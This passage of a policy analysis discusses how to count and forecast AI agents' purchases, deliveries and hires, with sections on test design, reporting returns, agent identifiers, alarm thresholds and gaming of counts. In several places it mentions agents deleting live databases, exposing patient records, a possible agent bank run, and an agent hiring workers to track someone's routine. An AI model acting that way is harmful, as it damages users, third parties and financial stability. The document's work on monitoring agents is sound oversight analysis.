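Now suppose that the average shop order costs £60, the average courier booking £12 and the average hired job £45. Suppose also that reviewers find a serious problem, such as a crime or a danger to someone's safety, in one in 10,000 shop orders, one in 1,000 courier bookings and one in 100 hired jobs.

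| Series | Actions | Money | Serious problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop orders | 25,000 | £1,500,000 | 2.5 |
| Courier bookings | 2,000 | £24,000 | 2 |
| Hired jobs | 980 | £44,000 | 10 |

Hired jobs rank last by number, second by money and first by severity. An index weighted by severity would count a courier booking as 10 shop orders and a hired job as 100. It would total 143,000, with hired jobs making up more than two-thirds. Uncertainty about hired jobs alone means the index could be anywhere from 115,000 to 281,000. If it doubled, a forecaster couldn't tell whether agents were hiring more people or the overlap between two lists had shrunk.

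### Signs that a published figure has skipped a step

- It gives a very small share with no false alarm rate, or doesn't report how many known human orders the publisher tested.
- It gives a growth multiple without the number of orders behind it. Forter's 197-fold rise is an example.
- The detector changed, or began to recognise a new agent, partway through the series, and nobody reran it on the earlier data.
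- The total adds tool calls, payments and deliveries together, with no account of how the publisher matched them.
- It estimates unseen actions from two sources of the same kind, or leaves out the size of the overlap.
- It presents one company's customers as a whole country or the whole world.
- It has no range, or the range covers only chance variation and treats coverage as known.
- It treats incident records as a rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that none of its own counts estimates how often failures happen.
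- It is an index whose weights are secret, or changed between one edition and the next.

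## Testing whether the indicator predicts anything

Even a carefully corrected count of agents' orders, deliveries and hires is a leading indicator only if it improves forecasts of some later outcome. The published series are too short to show whether it does, but forecasters can set up the test now.

### Choosing the outcome

The obvious candidates are later transactions, effects on jobs, and harm.

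Later transactions are the easiest outcome to measure, but this year's orders will help predict next year's just because most time series stay close to their recent values. A better test would use two separate sources. For example, it could check whether orders in developers' tool-call logs predict the agent bookings that couriers report three months later.

Effects on jobs are still far too small for any employment survey to detect. Even if all 500 trips that agents ordered through Uber in Halloween week were extra work, they raised Uber's total for the week by less than 0.0002%. The direction is also uncertain, because an agent that orders office supplies may create work for couriers and remove it from office staff. A forecaster should name the occupation in advance, or choose a narrower outcome, such as the hours that labour platforms pay for on jobs posted by agents.

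Serious harm matters most to regulators, but it is rare. Suppose agents' physical actions cause an average of one serious injury a year. If the number of actions doubled and the risk per action stayed the same, the average would rise to two. The chance of two or more injuries in a year would be 26% at the old rate and 59% at the new one, so one year's total couldn't show whether the rate had changed. A change would show up sooner in frequent, minor harms, such as refund claims for purchases nobody wanted.

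### Is physical reach a guide to danger?

A count of physical actions would omit digital ones, even though a single digital action can do more damage than many physical ones, such as deliveries. Stein notes that agents in ordinary use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patients' records by mistake. He also describes a possible "agent bank run", in which many agents withdraw money at once. Of the 73 agent incidents on the AI Incident Database's list, only two clearly involved a physical action.

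Physical orders might track overall risk indirectly, since people who let agents buy sofas may also give them more authority over files and bank accounts. But approval settings and spending limits measure that authority more directly.

The objection seems right, and it narrows the range of outcomes the indicator can forecast. A count of physical actions could plausibly help forecast demand for couriers, complaints about unexpected deliveries or visitors, and crimes that hired workers unknowingly assist. A regulator worried about wiped databases or bank runs needs a different data series.

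### The expected order of events

If agents' activity spreads in stages, the evidence should appear in this order: tool publication, downloads, tool calls, transactions, and incidents. This is a hypothesis, and any of these stages might not lead to the next.

| Stage | Why it might rise before the next stage | How the next stage could rise without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools published | An agent can't call a courier's tool until somebody writes one | Agents use general tools that already exist |
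| Tools downloaded | Developers install many tools before agents call them | The provider runs the tool on its own computers |
| Tool calls | Agents search and compare before they buy | Users approve more of the purchases that agents propose |
| Transactions | More orders create more chances for a mistake | A new product attracts reporters in its first weeks |

The record already contains exceptions to this sequence. The autumn surge in agent orders came mainly from Meta's Muse, which clicks through shops' ordinary pages, so no shop had to publish a tool for it first. Incidents haven't reliably come last either. OpenAI's Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs in February 2025. Forter's figures imply that nine months later, in the comparable days of the peak season, its whole network handled only about 80 agent orders.

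The date of the first event in a series depends heavily on luck and publicity, so a better comparison uses the dates when each series began sustained growth. One possible rule is to use the first month in which a series has been at least double a fixed starting level for three months. Forecasters should choose the rule before looking at the dates.

Some of the correlations are likely to be spurious. Five series make ten pairs, and testing each pair at six time lags makes 60 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of those would look significant by chance. Two series that are both growing quickly will also appear related even if they are not. The number of public MCP tools grew 36-fold in 13 months, so it would correlate with almost anything else that grew over the same period. Testing whether a speed-up in one series comes before a speed-up in another would be more informative.

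### The calendar example

One documented case fits the expected order. The volunteer's Google Calendar server came out in December 2024, before the official tools of April and August 2025. Stein uses this case to argue that published tools are early indicators.

The case is weak evidence, partly because the volunteer's server appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic released MCP. The gap therefore mostly measures how long two companies took to build a product, and it might have been much the same for a service that hardly anyone wanted.

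The example also shows only that a volunteer's tool appeared before official ones, not whether downloads, calls or completed bookings followed in order. And because Stein chose it after the official tools existed, it couldn't have contradicted his claim.

A fair test needs two lists. The first covers every official connection that the main assistants offer, and records whether a volunteer's version came first. The second covers every volunteer tool published in a given month, and records whether an official version followed within a year. Suppose 45 of 50 official connections (90%) had an earlier volunteer version, but volunteers had published tools for 5,000 services. Only 0.9% of those services would have gained an official connection, so a new volunteer tool would be almost useless for predicting an official one. Download counts might improve the prediction, and a forecaster could check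 whether official versions followed the 100 most downloaded tools more often than the rest.

Stein's approximate dates could also produce a lead time that never existed, because a checkout tool added to an older server appears in his data with the server's date. Tests of lead times should use the date each tool was added, recovered from GitHub's version history.

### A test procedure

The test has four steps:

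1. Write down the outcome, the sources, the time lag and the scoring rule before collecting the test data.
2. Save every figure on the day it comes out, and let each forecast use only what was available at the time.
3. Make a rival forecast that ignores the indicator, for example by assuming that the outcome keeps growing at its latest rate.
4. Score both forecasts on outcomes that came after the forecasters had fixed their methods.

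Saving the original figures matters because publishers revise both data and forecasts. Forter updates its Black Friday page as new data arrive. eMarketer's *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT* (2026) puts this year's sales through AI platforms at $19.74 billion, roughly 4% below the firm's December 2025 projection of about $20.6 billion. Anyone scoring the December forecast has to use the original figure.

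In the invented example below, a courier firm reports how many bookings agents made each quarter. Agents made 800 bookings and then 1,000 in the two quarters before the test. The forecast without the indicator repeats the previous quarter's growth rate. The forecast with the indicator also uses developers' tool-call logs.

| Quarter | Actual bookings | Forecast without the indicator | Forecast with the indicator |
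|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,440 | 1,650 |
| 3 | 2,200 | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 2,690 | 2,600 |

On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.16 without the indicator and 1.09 with it. Errors are given as factors because the series is growing fast, so errors measured in bookings would give the latest quarter too much weight. The indicator improved the forecast in three of the four quarters. That isn't convincing, because a useless indicator with an even chance of helping each quarter would do at least as well 31% of the time. Monthly figures would give a larger sample, although neighbouring months aren't independent.

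Forecasters commonly score yes-or-no predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A single question provides little evidence about a forecaster or an indicator, so the comparison should cover dozens of questions about different companies, countries and dates.

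Forecasters should also compare the count with other predictors that are easy to collect. Visa (2026) launched a benchmark in November that gave 22 AI models 15 shopping challenges, such as choosing a television for someone who hadn't specified what they needed. The models passed 57.2% of the runs, and the best model passed 82.2%. One round can't show whether better scores come before more purchases, but forecasters could test this if Visa repeats the benchmark.

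### How Google Flu Trends drifted

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of an indicator that fit past data well but later gave inaccurate estimates. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu levels from searches, one or two weeks ahead of official US figures. Its engineers had tested about 50 million search terms against past flu data and kept the 45 that worked best together. With so many candidates, some were bound to match the flu season by chance, or because they were popular in winter. The model underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual season, and Google then revised the model.

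In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that Google Flu Trends later erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suggested that Google's changes to its search engine were part of the cause. For example, when Google began suggesting related searches, people may have searched for flu terms more often without being any sicker. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

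Counts of agents' actions could drift in the same way. If coding agents started installing MCP servers automatically, downloads would rise even if nobody wanted more deliveries. An indicator fitted to 2025, when protocols were the main new route for agent purchases, would have been misleading in autumn 2026, when Muse began buying through ordinary web pages.

Lazer and colleagues also found that a simple forecast of current flu levels from three-week-old official data was more accurate than Google's estimates, but that combining the two worked better than either alone. An indicator that can't replace slow official data may therefore still be worth adding to it, provided someone keeps checking it against the official figures and adjusting it.

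### Visa's forecast for 2026

Visa (2025) predicted on 18 December 2025 that "millions of consumers" would complete purchases through AI agents by the 2026 holiday season. At the time, Visa and its partners had completed hundreds of such transactions.

Other versions of the forecast would be easier or harder to meet. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported it as millions of purchases, which could include many by the same shopper. Digital Transactions' *Visa Predicts Agentic Commerce Will Be Mainstream in 2026* (2025) put the deadline at the start of the holiday season. Visa's executives also made vaguer predictions. Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025) reported Jack Forestell's view that 2026 could be the first season in which agents made a measurable share of purchases. In Bloomberg Government's *Visa’s Jenkyn Sees 2026 as the Year of AI-Assisted Shopping* (2025),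 Oliver Jenkyn expected "AI-supported shopping" to become fully mainstream.

| Forecast for 2026 | Version given by | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make a measurable share of purchases | Axios | Met, though the share is tiny |
| AI-supported shopping becomes mainstream | Bloomberg Government | Probably met, since 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task |
| Millions of purchases through agents by the holiday season | Digital Commerce 360 | Unclear |
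| Millions of consumers buy through agents by the holiday season | Visa | Unclear |
| The same, by the start of the season | Digital Transactions | Probably missed |

Published data can't settle Visa's own version, because the available estimates of agents' share of orders lead to opposite conclusions. Salesforce forecast $357 billion of online spending worldwide for Cyber Week, which is about 3.6 billion orders at Forter's average of $98 for a direct purchase. If agents placed one in 6,150 of those orders, they placed about 590,000, too few for even one million buyers that week. But at the higher estimate of 0.4%, they placed about 15 million, probably enough for millions of buyers. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports that Mastercard cited research with the 0.4% figure in July.

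The lower figure seems closer to the truth for purchases that agents complete themselves. The research cited by Mastercard counted "agent-mediated" transactions, which could include orders that people placed after an agent had helped. Still, Forter's merchants are only a sample, and Visa's forecast also covered purchases made before Cyber Week.

The evidence against the start-of-season version is stronger. On 1 September, agents were spending only about $24,000 a day through Stripe, or roughly 100 orders at Forter's average order value. A week later, PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reported Ryan McInerney's view that consumers weren't yet letting agents control payments. According to Hobart-Williams, he told investors in late October that it was "still very early in terms of the number of consumers" doing so.

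Visa could help test the forecast by publishing how many different cardholders had completed at least one purchase through an agent. It processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents. A count above two million would confirm the forecast, but a lower count wouldn't disprove it, because Visa can't recognise every agent that types in an ordinary card number, and some agents' purchases go through other networks.

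### A question that can be settled

A forecasting question should leave as little as possible to argue about afterwards. This one would suit a fraud-prevention firm that agreed in advance to publish the figures:

> Will AI agents place at least one in 1,000 of the online orders that the firm approves from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2027 (26 to 29 November)?

The rules would be:

- An order counts if an agent submitted it, even if a person approved the basket first. Clicking through from a chatbot or buying a product that AI recommended doesn't count.
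- The total covers all approved orders from the same merchants on the same days, including travel and digital goods. The firm also reports physical goods separately.
- Orders that customers later cancel or return stay in both totals.
- The firm publishes its detector's false alarm rate, which must be below one in 10,000, and corrects the share for errors.
- The answer depends on the first full figures published by 31 January 2028. Later revisions don't change it.
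- The firm gives the counts, because a share rounded to 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%.
- If the firm doesn't publish the figures, the question is void. Missing data doesn't count as a "no".
- Forecasts close on 31 October 2027.

The firm should first publish its 2026 share using the same definition, to give forecasters a reliable starting point. Manic's figure of one in 6,150 could serve as that starting point only if its source and method matched.

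Going from one in 6,150 to one in 1,000 in a year means rising 6.15-fold, or doubling every 4.6 months. Manic's figure is a single reading, so forecasters have to take a growth rate from another source. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a rise since last Black Friday that amounts to doubling every seven months. At that rate, the share would reach only about one in 1,900 in a year. Forter's 197-fold annual rise amounts to doubling every seven weeks, which would take the share past one in 1,000 by spring.

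Neither rate can simply continue. Forter's started from almost nothing, and if it kept rising 16-fold every 90 days for a year, agent orders would outnumber all orders. Shopify published no dollar figure for its agents' sales, and its 3.3-fold rise may include purchases that AI influenced but did not make. A sixfold rise seems more likely than not, because Muse and similar agents have had only one holiday season, but a ban by a few large shops or a drop in repeat purchases could prevent it.

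Lichtenberg reports a much bolder forecast from Accenture Song's Ndidi Oteh, who said agents could make 10% of US Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases next year. To reach 10%, the agents' share would have to double every 1.3 months from one in 6,150, or every 3.6 months from 1%. Because Oteh said only that this "could" happen, her forecast can't be scored unless she gives a probability.

### Existing questions and expert panels

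Some public forecasts already have usable rules. State of AI's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* predicts that a major retailer will report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout, excluding sales that AI merely influenced. The prediction also requires spending on advertising to agents to reach $5 billion, although no public tracker measures it. Because both conditions must be met, the prediction could fail on advertising even if it is right about shopping. It could also fail if a retailer passes 5% but doesn't report it. State of AI planned to grade the prediction in October 2026.

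Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) predicts that "agentic commerce" will make up 15% to 25% of US online retail by 2030. The forecast is less useful for testing an indicator because nobody can score it for years, and its definition of agentic commerce covers more than purchases that an agent completes.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus at one point gave a 95% chance that an AI shopping agent would achieve "significant commercial deployment" by the end of 2026, but that probability is hard to interpret without a precise threshold for "significant". Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) is clearer. It requires an AI to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment, before 2030. The 58 forecasters put the chance at 17.8%. The question is relevant to how far agents can act in the physical world because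 an AI could succeed by selling physical goods, but a single lucky business could be enough for a yes.

Expert panels can answer the same forecasting questions repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. Asking one expert for a best guess would hide both. The panel's eighth round, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, repeated a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040 and also covered how long a task AI models can complete.

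Those subjects are much broader than errands, but the panel's design would also work for errands. Panelists could forecast how many trips AI agents will order from hired drivers through Uber in Halloween week of 2027, with 500 as the starting point. Half the panel could see the latest counts of courier bookings and tool calls before answering, and the other half could see only Uber's past figures. If the half that saw the counts made more accurate forecasts over several such questions, the indicator would have helped.

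## Getting the data and setting thresholds

Uber, Forter and Stripe all published figures on agents' activity in autumn 2026, but each used its own definition and could stop publishing at any time. A statistics office or regulator that wanted a dependable series would have to ask the same companies the same questions every month, and decide in advance how large a change should cause concern.

### A minimal monthly return

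An AI agent has no legal identity, as JURIST points out, so the duty to report has to fall on a company. The best choice is usually the company that accepts the agent's request, because it knows whether the order is real. Labour platforms would report hired jobs, and couriers would report bookings. There are too many shops to ask each one, but fraud-prevention firms and payment processors could report on their behalf.

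This minimal return uses invented figures for a labour platform.

| Field | What the company reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Goods, delivery or hired person | Hired person |
| Stage | Actions that reached each stage | 900 requested, 400 accepted, 365 performed, 270 confirmed |
| Grade | Accepted actions that were instructed, delegated, under a standing mandate or unknown | 400 unknown |
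| Value | Total price of accepted actions | £18,000 |
| Means of detection | How the company knew that an agent was involved | 320 came through its connection for agents; its detector flagged 80 |
| Denominator | All accepted jobs, from people and agents | 250,000 jobs worth £11.3 million |

The company should count each action in the month when the agent requested it, and update the later stages for two months afterwards. Otherwise, a job requested on 30 November and done on 1 December would make November's completion rate look too low. The company should also report its detector's error rates and the date of any change to the detector. Serious problems, such as an injury or a crime, need a separate form with a short description, because somebody has to read these reports.

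A company that can't tell should enter "unknown", not zero. The platform in the example can't grade its jobs, but developers could supply the split by grade from a random sample of orders. The office would ask Meta, xAI and OpenAI first, because their agents placed 92% of the agent orders that Forter detected in late November 2026. It should use the developers' figures only for the split and not add them to the total.

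### Four ways to get the figures

Voluntary publication is the quickest way to get data, and it can produce useful numbers, such as Uber's count of 500 trips. But companies choose what to disclose. DoorDash gave no figure for its agent orders, so nobody will be able to tell next year whether they have grown. A statistics office could cheaply improve this by publishing a standard reporting form and inviting companies to use it.

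A sample survey can measure agents' purchases if it samples people, but not if it samples orders. If agents place one online order in 6,150, a random sample of 10,000 orders would contain only one or two placed by agents. But if 2% of adults let an agent buy something in a given month, a survey of 5,000 adults would find about 100 who did, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Respondents could also describe what they had asked the agent to do. However, surveys lag behind new technology. Stein notes that a tool giving agents access to a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, but that surveys of regulated companies still hadn't captured agents' wallets when he wrote in 2026.

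A legal duty on platforms would produce more comparable figures. The closest proposal is the AI AGENT Act, a US bill that Senator Mark Warner was introducing in July 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It would require online platforms with at least 50 million US customers to maintain an interface that agents can use on a user's behalf (DLA Piper, 2026). Providers would register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the agents would keep real-time records of their actions (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*).

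A register of agents wouldn't show how many actions they take, but the interface might make those actions easier to count, because agents that now click through a large shop's ordinary pages could move to a connection where the shop can identify them. The size threshold would exclude RentAHuman, which advertises fewer than 800,000 profiles. A regulator could still learn something about small marketplaces from their payment processors, since RentAHuman's payouts, for example, go through ordinary card and bank systems.

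Confidential access lets researchers do work that monthly totals can't support, such as matching a courier's bookings to a developer's logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of detail: aggregated, de-identified and identifiable. The monthly return needs only aggregated data. Researchers who estimate missing actions from the overlap between two lists need de-identified individual records, and someone investigating a crime may need names.

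A reasonable plan would start with a voluntary trial of the return at perhaps ten companies, alongside a household survey. If important companies refuse, the office could make only accepted actions and the denominator compulsory. These two are the easiest to check, and a forecaster can use them to calculate agents' share of activity.

### Existing powers and gaps

In the UK, the Office for National Statistics can compel businesses to answer surveys under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947. A 2017 law also lets the office demand data that larger companies already hold. The Bank of England can require information from the payment systems it supervises, including Visa's European arm.

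The FTC can order American companies to file special reports even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in September 2025 to question seven companies about AI chatbots that act as companions. The power suits a one-off study better than a monthly series, and the FTC generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions.

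The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but only to study systemic risks. Those risks probably include agents buying illegal goods but may not include agents making ordinary purchases, such as coffee. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires labour platforms to tell authorities how many people work through them, but not whether software hired those people.

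None of these powers requires a company to find out whether an agent placed an order. A shop that received the order through its ordinary web page could truthfully answer "unknown". National authorities would also struggle to compel answers from a small marketplace abroad, and a person who runs an agent on a home computer doesn't file business returns.

### Identifiers that travel with a request

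Agents could fill part of this gap by identifying themselves. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose that the company running an agent issue it with an identifier. For a courier booking, the process would work like this:

1. The company creates a two-part identifier, with one part for the AI system and one for this particular session with the user.
2. The agent's software sends the identifier with the booking request, alongside the two addresses.
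3. The courier checks that the identifier is genuine and stores it with the booking.
4. If the parcel turns out to be dangerous, investigators give the identifier to the company, which looks up the user's account.

The identifier could also link to a description of the system, its past incidents and any other agents it started. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think identifiers are most justified for large payments and for services that let agents contact people, such as platforms for hiring workers.

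JURIST gives an example where an identifier would help. An agent could learn someone's daily routine by paying one worker to note when that person leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and a third to record which car is parked at another address. Each listing would look harmless, and the monthly return would show only three accepted jobs. If all three carried the same identifier, the marketplace could see that one agent had posted them.

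*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that an ordinary login token doesn't link an agent's activity at one company to its activity at another, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can refer to. An office's coffee order would need a global identifier because the shop, the payment firm and the courier keep separate records.

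Even a global identifier would identify agents rather than orders. Two coffee orders from one session would share an identifier, so analysts would still need order numbers to remove duplicates. An agent that starts a new session every morning would also get a new identifier each time, so counting identifiers would overstate the number of agents.

The technical standard closest to use identifies agents less specifically. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the rules for Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's software signs its requests to websites. The identifier is the web address where the operator publishes its keys. No central body issues it, and it stays the same when the operator replaces a key. A shop could therefore learn that an order came from Meta's systems, but not which customer's agent sent it.

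A valid signature doesn't show that the user authorised the purchase. The simplest form doesn't cover the contents of the order, so someone who copied the signature could attach it to a different order at the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator can choose to sign the contents too, and a careful count would separate those orders from the rest. Search engines' crawlers can also sign their requests, so a signature identifies automated traffic but not necessarily an AI agent. A companion IETF draft describes a card on which operators would state their identity and purpose, which could help shops tell shopping agents from crawlers.

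Some of NIST's current work bears on grading actions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to connect an agent's actions to a person's approval and how to make logs that nobody can secretly alter. Their proposed project covers agents inside companies but leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, the ones a courier or labour platform would most need to identify. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses.

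All these schemes will miss agents whose operators don't take part. People who run their own agents have no company to issue identifiers, although Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest an automatic service could do it, like the one that gives websites free security certificates. A registered agent could also buy something for an unregistered one. Meunier and Major warn that you can't tell from an unsigned request whether a person or a program sent it, so a statistics office should not count unsigned orders as placed by people.

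### What activity logs would add

An identifier shows who sent a request, while a log records what happened before and after it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that both the company running the agent and each tool provider keep logs, but no single log covers a whole errand.

Some business customers pay for services that keep no logs, or delete them quickly. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A developer could still count these customers' orders by adding one to a running total whenever a shop accepts an order, without storing what the customer bought. Nobody could check the total later, so the developer should keep fuller records for a small sample of customers who agree.

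### Stein's measures for payments

Stein suggests that financial authorities monitor four things, and each needs a slightly different calculation.

The simplest measure is agents' share of all transactions, which authorities should calculate by both number and value. The second is concentration in particular markets or periods. Suppose agents make 10,000 of a million payments in a month, or 1%. If 40% of agents' payments fall in one hour of the day, when people make only 5% of theirs, agents make about 7.5% of the payments in that hour, which can't be seen from the monthly average.

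Correlated behaviour, Stein's third measure, shows up as unusually large swings. If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of withdrawing money on a given day and act independently, there will be between about 80 and 120 withdrawals on most days, with a standard deviation of 10. If the standard deviation were 50, the correlation between any two agents would still be only 0.0024, on a scale where 1 means that they always act together. So a correlation too weak to notice between two agents can cause large swings in the total when there are thousands of them. Paydays also make people act together, so authorities should compare agents' swings with people's on the same days.

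The fourth measure is early signs of stress in payment systems or markets that authorities can attribute to agents. Stein doesn't list particular signs, but refused payments, delayed transfers and a sudden rise in disputed purchases would be sensible to try.

He also calls for thresholds that mark where agents' activity becomes a risk to the whole system, but he doesn't propose any numbers. Transaction counts alone aren't enough to set them, because the danger from simultaneous withdrawals depends on how much cash a bank can pay out in a day. The authority would need a model of the bank as well as a count of the agents.

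### Setting an alarm

An alarm for serious harm is easier to design. Suppose serious cases have averaged four a month, and they happen independently. The chance of exactly *k* cases in a month comes from the Poisson formula:

**chance of k cases = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!**

The chances of 10 or more cases in a month add up to 0.8%, so an alarm set at 10 would go off by accident about once every 123 months, or once in ten years.

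A high threshold is slow to detect a real change. If the average rose to eight cases a month, an alarm set at ten would have a 28% chance of going off each month, so the regulator would wait three or four months on average. Setting it at eight would cut the average wait to less than two months but cause a false alarm about every 20 months. Using both thresholds makes sense. Eight cases in a month could prompt staff to read the reports and look for a common cause, and ten could prompt formal requests for data.

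The calculation fails when cases come in clusters. If each fault in an agent harms two people, an average of four cases a month means an average of two faults. Five faults are then enough to produce ten cases, and the chance of five or more in a month is 5.3%. False alarms would come every 19 months instead of every ten years. Regulators can avoid most of this problem by setting the alarm on the number of separate faults and reporting the number of victims beside it.

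Growing use also sets off the alarm. If agents carry out twice as many actions and each is as safe as before, the average doubles to eight cases a month. Harm has increased, and a regulator responsible for victims should respond, but the rise doesn't show that agents have become more dangerous. To detect a change in the risk per action, the regulator should raise the threshold as the number of actions rises.

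| Actions a month | Expected cases | Threshold | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 80,000 | 8 | 16 | 0.8% |
| 160,000 | 16 | 27 | 0.8% |

The threshold rises more slowly than the number of actions because chance variation becomes relatively smaller. The table also shows why the count of actions has to be fairly accurate. If the regulator knew only that agents had carried out between 40,000 and 160,000 actions, the right threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 27.

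The average of four a month is an estimate, since a year with 48 cases is consistent with a true average of about 3 to 5.3 a month. At 5.3, an alarm set at 10 would go off by accident about every two years. Regulators should therefore treat the first year's threshold as provisional. They should also limit the number of alarms they run, because with twelve separate series, each with a 0.8% monthly chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm in about one of every eleven months.

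### Gaming, disguise and privacy

Once a count affects investment or regulation, companies have reasons to distort it. A marketplace that wants to impress investors could count every request from a script as an agent's, while one that faces a new fee for agent bookings could report none. To check for underreporting, a regulator could have its own agents place 200 unannounced orders. If the company's records attribute 120 of them to agents, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. To check for inflation, the regulator could pick reported actions at random and ask for the matching payment and some evidence that an agent was involved. A company could recognise the test orders and treat them differently, so the regulator should place them from ordinary customer accounts, using several kinds of agent.

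Users may also hide their agents if a label leads to higher prices or a ban, which is the most serious objection to relying on identifiers. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026) describes a US bill that would make AI web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose, but a similar rule for shopping agents would be hard to enforce against someone using an ordinary browser. Rewards for labelling seem more promising. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that services slow down agents without identifiers rather than block them, and the AI AGENT Act would give trusted agents access to large platforms. Statistics offices should publish labelled and detected orders separately. If labelled orders fell in the month when a fee began and detected orders rose by a similar amount, it would be more likely that users were hiding their agents than that they were using them less.

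The privacy objection is strongest for logs and identifiers. A record of an agent's errands can show what its user buys and when the user is away, and a photograph from a hired worker can reveal where the worker was. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that governments could force companies to disclose which users are behind particular identifiers. Meunier and Major advise operators not to tie signing keys to individual people. This protects users but makes it harder to link errands like those in JURIST's example.

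A monthly return avoids most of these dangers because it contains only totals, and the statistics office can merge any category with fewer than ten actions into another before publishing the totals. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that access to names should require a compelling reason, approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. They also cite a precedent for routinely collecting names above a set size. The US regulator of futures markets collects the identities of large traders so that it can add up their activity across brokers.

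Merging small categories could hide an agent's first attempt to order a hazardous chemical. Companies should report such cases individually and confidentially to the regulator on the form for serious problems, leaving out the customer's name until an investigator shows a need for it.
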